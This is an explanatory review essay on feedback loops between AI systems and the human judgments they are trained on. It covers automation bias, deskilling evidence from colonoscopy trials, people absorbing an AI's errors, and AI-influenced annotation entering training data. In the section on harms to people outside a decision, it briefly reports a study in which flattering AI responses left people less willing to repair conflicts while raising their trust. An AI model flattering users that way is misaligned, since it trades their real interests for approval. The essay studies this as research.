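# Feedback loops between AI systems and the human judgment they are trained on

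## What is the loop between human judgment and the models trained on it?

Many AI systems learn by imitating human decisions. For example, a hospital, bank or website collects people's past decisions and trains a model to reproduce them in new cases. People then consult the model, which influences their decisions, and those decisions become training data for the next model. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, call this the human–AI feedback loop. The loop matters because help from an AI system can make a person's judgment better or worse, and the next model learns from the result either way.

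Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic model to help read chest scans. The doctor opens a scan, sees the model's suggested diagnosis, and enters a diagnosis in the patient's record. Every January the clinic trains a new model on the past year's records. If this year's model tends to miss one unusual kind of pneumonia, a few doctors who would have spotted it on their own see "no finding" on the screen, doubt themselves, and enter "no finding". In January those scans are added to the training data as examples of healthy lungs. The new model misses that pneumonia a little more often than the old one did, and the doctors use it for the next year's diagnoses.

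Four links make up the circle:

1. Reliance: the doctors let the model's output settle the diagnosis, or strongly anchor it, with little checking of their own.
2. Changed judgment: they reach a different diagnosis from the one they would have reached alone.
3. Recording: the clinic stores that diagnosis as the doctor's.
4. Retraining: the clinic fits the next model to the stored diagnoses, and the model learns to reproduce them.

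Relying on AI means more than using it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve the term "AI delegation" for cases where someone uses an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with limited verification, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than usual. Prescribing a drug because a chatbot suggested it probably counts, while asking the chatbot for background on the drug may not. They also concede that most existing studies measure willingness, adoption or self-reported use, so nobody knows how common delegation in this sense is.

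Assisted judgment is what a doctor decides after seeing the model's output on a case, and unaided judgment is what the doctor would decide without it. A model may change only the assisted judgment, in which case switching it off restores the doctor's old performance at once. Years of working with the model may also weaken the doctor's unaided judgment. Either change can sustain the loop, because the clinic stores the assisted diagnosis. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of clinical AI, describes only the change in assisted judgment, in which clinicians accept wrong recommendations and the algorithm relearns the same mistakes.

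### Labels and ground truth

The diagnosis in the record is a label, a recorded human answer that a model learns to reproduce. The ground truth is the correct answer, here the actual state of the patient's lungs, whether or not anyone has recorded it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual method. The ground truth is unknown when someone has to decide, so developers use past cases to fit a model that predicts each case's label from its known features (here, the scan). Fitting means adjusting the model so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If the labels are wrong in some consistent way, a model that copies the mistake scores better against them than one that gets the case right.

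Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared a neural network trained on correct answers with the same network trained on people's answers. Participants glanced at arrays of twelve faces and reported whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The experimenters had built the arrays, so they knew the correct answers. The network got 96 percent of new arrays right when trained on the correct answers and 66 percent when trained on the participants' answers.

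The participants' answers were right only 63 percent of the time, and the network trained on them was slightly more accurate. But the participants had called 53 percent of the arrays "more sad" when the true share was half, and the network called 65 percent of them sad. Errors that differ from person to person partly cancel out when a model fits thousands of them, but a bias that people share remains, and in this experiment it grew. This is a problem for clinics, because doctors who all consult the same model are liable to share its biases.

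In many fields the ground truth is never known, or is known late and only for a few patients, and developers treat the label as the truth. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) gives evidence that when developers treat labels a language model helped produce as fixed truth, those labels can silently bias the models they train. The study uses physicians' labels as its own standard of truth, with the caveat that physicians also miscalculate and disagree.

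Retraining here means repeatedly fitting a new model to data gathered while the previous one was in use. The closest study of the clinic's predicament is a simulation by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. They trained models on about 31,000 intensive-care cases to predict which patients would die. They assumed that a patient wrongly predicted to die might receive palliative care instead of treatment, and die as a result. To simulate this, they changed the recorded outcome of each false alarm from survival to death, with a probability representing clinicians' trust in the model. Then they updated the model on the altered records and repeated the procedure.

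With complete trust, the rate of false alarms kept rising with further updates, while partial trust slowed the rise. Yearly updating clearly beat leaving an early model alone when there was no feedback, but with feedback, the model left unchanged since 1997 performed better. No clinician took part, and the experimenters wrote the rule that turned errors into labels, so the study shows what would follow from such a rule, not how often hospitals follow it. In a sequel, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe the end state as a model that predicts its own outputs. The model can look stable or even improved as this happens, because the only labels available for checking it are the ones it has corrupted.

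In the intensive-care case, unlike the clinic, the record is correct, because the patient did die. The prediction changed the outcome rather than the record. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as a loop in which a model induces decisions that confirm its own predictions. Predictive policing is a well-known similar case. A program sends officers where past records show the most crime, the officers find more crime there because they are present to see it, and their reports go back into the program.

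### Three ways judgment can degrade

"Worse judgment" could mean that people's judgment has become less accurate, less independent of other people's, or less attentive to burdens on others. Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the other two.

Accuracy is the easiest to test when there is a ground truth. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 percent to about 46 percent among very experienced readers. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The experiment shows that deliberately wrong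 suggestions made radiologists less accurate while they were using them, but not whether the same radiologists later read worse without the machine.

People's judgments can become less independent even as they become more accurate. Suppose three doctors vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and each is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If all three instead always follow a model that is right 85 percent of the time, each doctor improves by five points, but the majority's accuracy falls to 85 percent because they all give the same answer. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno connect this worry to algorithmic monoculture, an idea from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that a shared algorithm may leave society worse off even when it makes each user more accurate individually.

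People's judgments can become less independent even on matters of taste, where there is no right answer. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model people who can get exactly the text they want from an AI system, but only if they spend effort explaining it. Many settle for something near the default, so the output varies less than users' preferences do. If that output trains the next system, the range can narrow further with each round. In the model, variety can also return for a while, because users with unusual tastes may quit or explain what they want in more detail once the default is too far from it.

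The remaining sense concerns people outside the decision. A doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic may satisfy the patient while adding to drug resistance that will harm strangers. The best direct evidence of this kind of neglect comes from personal quarrels, not medicine. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering AI responses can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while raising their trust in the system. Neither an accuracy test nor a measure of how varied people's answers are would detect this effect.

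### How the loop differs from model collapse

AI systems "eating their own output" usually refers to model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety in models that developers train repeatedly on model-generated data. Each model produces rare things a little too rarely, so the next model is trained on fewer of them, and over several rounds they disappear. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a loop with no fresh human data ends with the model producing a single outcome.

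In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained a model to write hospital discharge summaries using real ones, then retrained it on its own summaries over successive generations. Two physicians edited a sample from each generation until it was fit for use, and later generations needed heavier corrections. The physicians only judged the results at the end, and no one reviewed or corrected the summaries before they were used to train the next generation.

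In the imaginary clinic, a doctor looked at each scan and entered each diagnosis, so a filter that searched the records for machine-written text would find nothing to remove. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call model collapse "a loop in the data" and place the loop that concerns them "one step upstream, in people", whose behaviour the models have partly shaped before anyone records it as human. The usual remedies for collapse, such as filtering out synthetic text or paying people for fresh data, assume a human baseline that AI has not influenced, and it is disputed whether one still exists.

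The border is not always sharp. A doctor who clicks "accept" on two hundred suggestions in an afternoon has legally produced two hundred human labels, but perhaps none of them reflects the doctor's own judgment. *Technohybridism* (2026), which studies how AI changes a community's language, distinguishes the social loop by selection, meaning that a person or an institution has to let the machine's contribution through before it lasts. It adds that the social loop can have consequences without any retraining. Doctors could pick up a model's habits and pass them on to their students even if the clinic never built another model.

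### When the loop does harm

A loop is harmful only if each step passes the error to the next and no outside correction is strong enough to cancel it. The first condition fails more easily than alarmed accounts suggest. If the clinic's doctors routinely overrule the faulty suggestion, the error does not enter their diagnoses. If the clinic trains its models on laboratory results instead of diagnoses, a doctor swayed by the suggestion harms the patient but does not mislead the next model, at least as long as the doctor's opinion does not decide who gets tested.

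Outside correction means information that does not come through the influenced judgments, such as the laboratory finding that a "healthy" lung was infected. How much is enough depends on the case. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of the loop in which users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, the next model trains on those favourites, and users' tastes drift toward whatever the model now produces. With no other data, an option that starts far enough ahead ends up as the only one. If a large enough share of fixed reference data is mixed in at every round, the system settles in the same place wherever it began, though whether that place is a good one depends on what the reference data contain.

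Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model human ability, data quality and model capability with one set of equations, and conclude that a single loop can improve all three, hold them steady or degrade them. They decline when heavy reliance on AI is combined with too little outside correction, such as education or careful data selection. Wu, Kang and colleagues present this as a framework, not a tested model. Their claim that there is a tipping point at a critical level of reliance deserves less weight, because with the simple formulas in their simulation, the equilibrium is stable at every level of reliance above zero and declines smoothly as reliance grows.

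The loop could improve both human judgment and the models. Glickman and Sharot note that people's judgments get better when they work with an accurate AI system, and better judgments make better labels. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes how this might happen when people correct a model's attempts to locate objects in images. Cues show people where the model is uncertain, and they fix those places. The next model then locates objects more accurately and estimates its uncertainty better, which improves the cues. The paper presents this as a possibility over repeated rounds, with the risk that people who learn to trust the cues may stop inspecting whatever the model has not flagged. Any error the model makes with confidence would then enter the training data as a label that a person has approved.

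## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgment?

Suppose the clinic grows suspicious of its records, switches the model off for a month, and trains the next model only on what the doctors decide alone. This works if the doctors still read scans as well as they did before the model arrived. If working with the model has changed their unaided judgment, that month's labels will reflect its influence even though it was switched off. Most research on AI and productivity doesn't show whether this has happened, because it measures people only while the AI is available. Researchers have to test people without the AI after they have used it.

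Deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after a period of working with automation, is the usual name for the worry. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung procedures, ties the word to one cause, reduced independent practice. But at least four processes could make people decide worse around AI, and they should look different once it is off:

- Lack of practice: the AI does the work that used to keep the skill up. The skill fades over months or years and returns only with renewed practice.
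- Anchoring: a person sees the AI's answer first and adjusts too little from it. With no answer on the screen there is nothing to adjust from, so the effect should vanish at once.
- Lowered vigilance: people who expect a machine to catch things look less carefully. They know as much as ever, and should recover once they get used to being on their own.
- Learning the AI's errors: people absorb the AI's rule, mistakes included, and apply it to new cases. Their errors should match the AI's, and may outlast it.

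Automation bias can come from anchoring or lowered vigilance, and does not by itself imply a lasting loss of judgment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors did significantly worse on written cases than those who received error-free suggestions. Like the experiment with wrong mammogram suggestions, this trial tested people's judgment only while they had assistance.

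### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence on unaided judgment comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

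*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced AI to help detect polyps. After that, the date of an examination determined at random whether the AI was on. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The share of their unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

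The random dates allow a fair comparison between AI and no AI in the months after the introduction, but not between before and after. All four centres got the AI within three weeks of one another, and the study has no similar group of doctors who went without it, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors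 spent looking. They may have hurried because they had so many more patients to see.

Budzyń and colleagues answer some of these objections. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and after adjustment for sex, age and the reason for the examination, the odds of finding one were still 31 percent lower. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that two other measures did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker for one of them, the number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was proportionally about the same as the drop in the detection rate, and it only just missed statistical significance. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, held steady, so if the doctors were missing more adenomas, the additional ones were mostly less dangerous.

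In the months after the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations that used it. That was more than they found on days without it, but less than they had found before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a hint that trials overstate AI's benefit, since doctors in the unassisted group may already have lost some skill. Another possible explanation is that the patients changed. If the people coming off the waiting list had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a "signal", its term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to this kind of confounding, which seems about right.

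A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
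|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors at any point. It helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. Their apparent gain afterwards largely disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations, which matters because three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but conclude that the AI caused neither learning nor deskilling.

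This trial has no comparison group either. The inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after they started. Doctors normally improve in that time, so ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill. The trial would also not detect extra misses of polyps under five millimetres. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. A drop as steep as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a small one remains possible.

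Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in the Polish doctors may fade once doctors stop using AI.

That would point to lowered vigilance more than to lack of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They say this to rule out other trends over time, but it also makes it implausible that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like within three months. They suggest that people who come to rely on a machine's recommendations become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the machine is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a detection system was running, and another in which readers of mammograms detected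 less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment tested people who knew they were working alone, so the explanation is still only a reasonable guess.

Doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI may even find more adenomas when they later work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unassisted examinations that each performed after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the system's frequent alerts had taught them to inspect the bowel thoroughly, though more than a third of the timings are missing. Despite the 6,000 patients, the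 study compared only six doctors. Trainees' detection rates can range from 14 to 36 percent, so a gap of five points could easily reflect who happened to be in which group.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall after an AI system was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. They warn that the passage of time is itself a likely cause of improvement over three years.

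### Keeping the AI's mistakes

Doctors who learned an AI's errors would make the same specific mistakes as the AI, whereas doctors who merely looked less carefully would miss a bit of everything. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes an experiment designed to detect such learned errors. Participants looked at squares made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, which stood for tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was in the majority. Some participants also saw advice from a supposed AI, which was always wrong about samples with 40 percent dark and 60 percent light cells and right about every other kind.

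In the second of three experiments, 100 people judged 60 samples with advice from an AI, and 99 judged them without it. Everyone then judged 25 more samples alone. On the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong, the people who had worked with it made errors 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the others. In the third experiment, the bias hardly faded after the advice stopped. Participants got 37 percent of these samples wrong with the advice and 33 percent afterward, although 81 percent of all participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

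Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have been slow to start paying attention again, or may have learned the AI's rule. The pattern of errors favours learning, at least in part. The AI had been right about samples with 60 percent dark cells, which are just as hard to judge as those with 40 percent. Inattentive people should get both kinds wrong, but these participants misjudged the 60 percent samples only 1 or 2 percent of the time. They also leaned towards the AI's bias on evenly split samples, on which it had never advised them. In the second experiment, they sided with that bias on 2.9 out of five such samples, compared with 2.2 for people who had never had advice.

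*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found the effect again and tested whether a warning could prevent it. In one experiment, some participants read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations. Later, working alone, they got about 14 percent of the critical samples wrong, compared with 24 to 31 percent among unwarned participants. In another experiment, even the warned participants made more errors than a group that never had AI advice.

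The participants were students and online volunteers who spent about 15 minutes on an unfamiliar task with an AI designed to make the same glaring mistake repeatedly. A radiologist with 20 years of experience has much more knowledge to weigh against a model's suggestions. Still, of the four processes, this is the worst for the loop. If all the doctors learn a mistake from the same model, it does not cancel out in training, as scattered careless errors partly would, and it appears even in the labels they make without the AI. Glickman and Sharot also found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased.

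People can learn good rules from an AI in the same way. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, describes a clinician named Rickard who treats children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. While the hospital was testing a model without using it to guide care, Rickard began to predict its output. Over three years, she cut the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans from 80 to 58 percent. The hospital's researchers call this "induced belief revision" and judge that it was good for the patients. The evidence is one clinician's before-and-after record, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study. It does suggest that a professional's decisions can move toward a model's without anyone telling her to follow its advice.

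### Trials with learners

Randomized trials with students and online volunteers have mostly tested whether people who do a task with AI can later do it alone. The results vary a lot.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants were given an AI assistant that already had the solutions. Everyone then worked on three more problems without the assistant. Those who had the assistant earlier solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

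The true gap is probably smaller. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with an AI could easily pass that test. This excluded 43 of the 163 people who had no AI but only 6 of the 191 who did. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71 percent for the AI group against 77 percent for the others, with no significant difference in skipping. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 percent against 89 percent and again skipped more.

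The losses were concentrated among the people who asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, they solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who had access and ignored it solved 89 percent, well above the group with no AI. The AI can hardly have caused that, so some of these gaps must come from differences between the people who made each choice.

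The skipping suggests that part of the effect is reduced effort. Participants earned the same whether they tried or not, and people who have just watched an AI solve a problem in seconds may find it tedious to solve the next one themselves. Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more when they could use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half of the lab sessions allowed AI. On a test right afterwards, without AI, students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better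 essays unaided.

The two set-ups differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time available and paid students according to how well they did, so students gained nothing by finishing early. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Most used it to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had lost that advantage a week later.

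Other trials fall on both sides. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. They did 48 percent better on the practice problems and 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.
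- Shen and Tamkin asked software engineers to learn a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards, and did not finish significantly faster.
- Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied, without telling them in advance. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.
- Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise expressing empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved a great deal.

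Fan concludes that the effects of relying on AI range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and seem to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves. No trial has directly randomized how much of the thinking people do, so this explanation remains a well-supported guess. Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

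Studies that follow people for longer are mostly observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except among programmers on the rosters of elite contests. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items right after a session with AI declined from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so boredom could explain the decline. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. This difference may exist because weaker players asked for help more often.

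Nearly all of these trials are about skills that people were still acquiring. A student who copies answers and then fails the exam has failed to gain a skill through lack of practice, rather than lost one. The trials are good evidence that this happens when AI supplies the answers, but they provide little evidence about whether an expert's skill decays. Testing that would take a trial lasting years, with a comparison group of experts who never use AI. The distinction matters less for the feedback loop than it might seem, because today's trainees will supply the labels in ten years' time, and a clinic's records do not show whether a doctor forgot how to spot pneumonia or never learned.

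### Does it matter if a skill is lost?

Someone could accept all of this and not be worried. Few people can still do long division by hand, and this causes little trouble. If AI is always available and a doctor does better with it, then how well the doctor does alone matters little. The evidence for this benefit is stronger than the evidence for deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found by breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* accepts that people may be less capable when the AI is taken away, but finds the field evidence for this limited and notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests the opposite.

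Fan observes that when past technologies took over simple mental work, schools adapted by teaching harder things. Fan doubts that this will happen by itself again, because students now hand over the harder things too. In a large set of student conversations with an AI system, creating and analysing were the kinds of work students delegated most. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a machine can do fractions.

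Whether or not those worries are justified in general, the comparison with calculators doesn't hold for a model that learns from its users. A calculator would be just as accurate if everyone forgot long division, because its arithmetic doesn't come from the people who use it. But if doctors' judgment got worse, a diagnostic model trained on their later diagnoses could get worse too.

When a doctor removes a growth during a colonoscopy, a pathologist can examine it under a microscope, so a false alarm gets corrected regardless of the doctor's skill. Nobody examines a growth the doctor misses, so it enters the training data as normal tissue, like the clinic's missed pneumonia. If we take the Polish figures at face value, about six in every hundred patients would enter the records as free of adenomas although the same doctors would have found one a few months earlier. The AI was switched off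 during these examinations, so a developer might choose them as data it had not influenced.

The same goes for people who check labels instead of supplying them. Doctors who only approve a model's readings of scans still need to be able to read scans themselves, or they won't notice what the model missed. If they lack that skill, the next model depends on outside correction, for instance from a hospital that follows its patients for years and records which of them develop cancer. That correction comes only after patients whose growths the doctors missed have been harmed.

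## How do AI-influenced judgments become training data?

If a clinic's doctors get worse at reading scans, the next model is affected only if someone trains it on their diagnoses. Human judgments reach models by four main routes. Companies pay people to label data, some of whom see AI suggestions as they work. Hospitals and other institutions train models on their own records. Chat companies collect their users' ratings. Developers gather ordinary text from the web, where many writers now read or use AI text every day. The evidence is strongest for paid labelling, because researchers can run experiments on it, and weakest for ordinary web text.

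### Paid annotation

Annotation means attaching labels to data so that a model can learn from them. The work is tedious, and language models can produce a passable first attempt, so many projects show annotators a model's label and ask them to correct it. The developer hopes this will produce human-approved labels at a lower cost than having people label the data from scratch.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing an AI's suggestions changes the labels people choose. Annotators worked mainly with 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccines, tagging each with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "basing decisions on data". Five people read each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4,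 either as a line of text or already highlighted on the screen. The majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested tags when annotators worked unaided, and 81 to 87 percent when they saw the suggestions.

Developers often summarize a model's performance on such a task with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's tags that people also applied, with recall (R), the share of people's tags that the model also applied. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), which equals twice the number of shared tags divided by the sum of the model's tags and people's tags. Suppose a model attaches a tag to 20 excerpts and people attach it to 10, with 7 in common. The F1 score is 14/30, or about 0.47. If people then see the model's suggestions and attach the tag to 18 excerpts, 15 of which the model also tagged, the score rises to 30/38, or about 0.79, even though the model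 hasn't changed.

The example is invented, but the scores match the experiment. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided tags and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. The corresponding averages for Meta's Llama were 0.44 and 0.79. A developer who tests a model against labels it helped to produce will therefore greatly overestimate how good it is, or at least how closely it matches what people would have said on their own. Anyone who uses the labels to study the conversations may be misled too. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while annotators with suggestions found it in 19.

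The experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse, because the task has no ground truth. In a preliminary test, even unaided annotators agreed with one another only weakly to moderately. With 20 themes to consider, people probably overlook some that apply, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's more closely than either model's labels matched those of unaided people. The models may both detect themes that people miss, or they may both apply the themes in a way that people don't.

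The loss of independence is much clearer. Of GPT-4's tags, 8 percent were chosen by all five annotators when they worked unaided, and 38 percent when the screen highlighted the tags in advance. Researchers normally treat agreement among five people as a sign that a label is reliable, but here much of the agreement arose because the annotators had seen the same suggestions. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident, though they were no faster and did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

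People also accept wrong AI suggestions on tasks that have correct answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did.

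In ordinary annotation work, correcting a label nearly always takes more effort than accepting it, so errors can plausibly survive review. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who reviewed machine suggestions left errors that were more systematic than those people made alone, and training doesn't average out systematic errors.

Annotators may follow AI suggestions on one part of a judgment and keep their own view on another. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 people marked and labelled segments of video. AI suggestions brought their start and end times closer together but barely changed the variety of labels they used. The study was a small pilot, so it offers at most a hint of this pattern.

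In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the suggestions. Annotators may also use AI when nobody has offered it, or when the rules forbid it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how often this happens. About half a year after ChatGPT's release, the researchers hired 44 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts. A program trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries classed 21 of them (46 percent) as AI-written, or 15 (33 percent) under a stricter threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. The researchers had also chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

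Later estimates differ widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. On Mechanical Turk, over 80 percent of responses showed such signs. On Prolific, a rival platform, fewer than 10 percent did, and none did when the survey asked people not to use AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. The two studies also measured different things, which helps explain the gap. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have had AI help with a written answer, even if only with the grammar, while the other study mainly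 looked for surveys that a chatbot had filled in by itself.

Some AI-written answers from crowd workers stay in the data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most in language technology and related fields. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 38 had done so to train models, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers. More than half of those 44 discarded suspect answers, but six kept some without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

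Some contractors who help train models for leading AI companies use AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article in 404 Media, reports that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for this. More than ten thousand people can be working on such projects, and one contractor said that people use AI "all the time". Mercor, a company that recruits some of these workers, says that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. The article relies on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it shows that the practice occurs but not how often.

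A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer contributes no judgment, and the result resembles model collapse. The case is less clear when a contractor asks a chatbot which of two replies is better, thinks it over, and mostly agrees. This is an assisted judgment, and like the clinic's diagnoses, it contains no wording that would reveal the machine's influence. If the chatbot comes from another company, the model being trained can pick up a competitor's errors through people its developer hired for their independent opinion.

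### Professional records

The imaginary clinic's scan labels are the diagnoses its doctors make while treating patients. These labels are plentiful and cheap because the clinic doesn't pay doctors separately to produce them. But relying on diagnoses from patient care also makes it hard to keep the data free of AI influence, because doctors should use the model if it helps patients.

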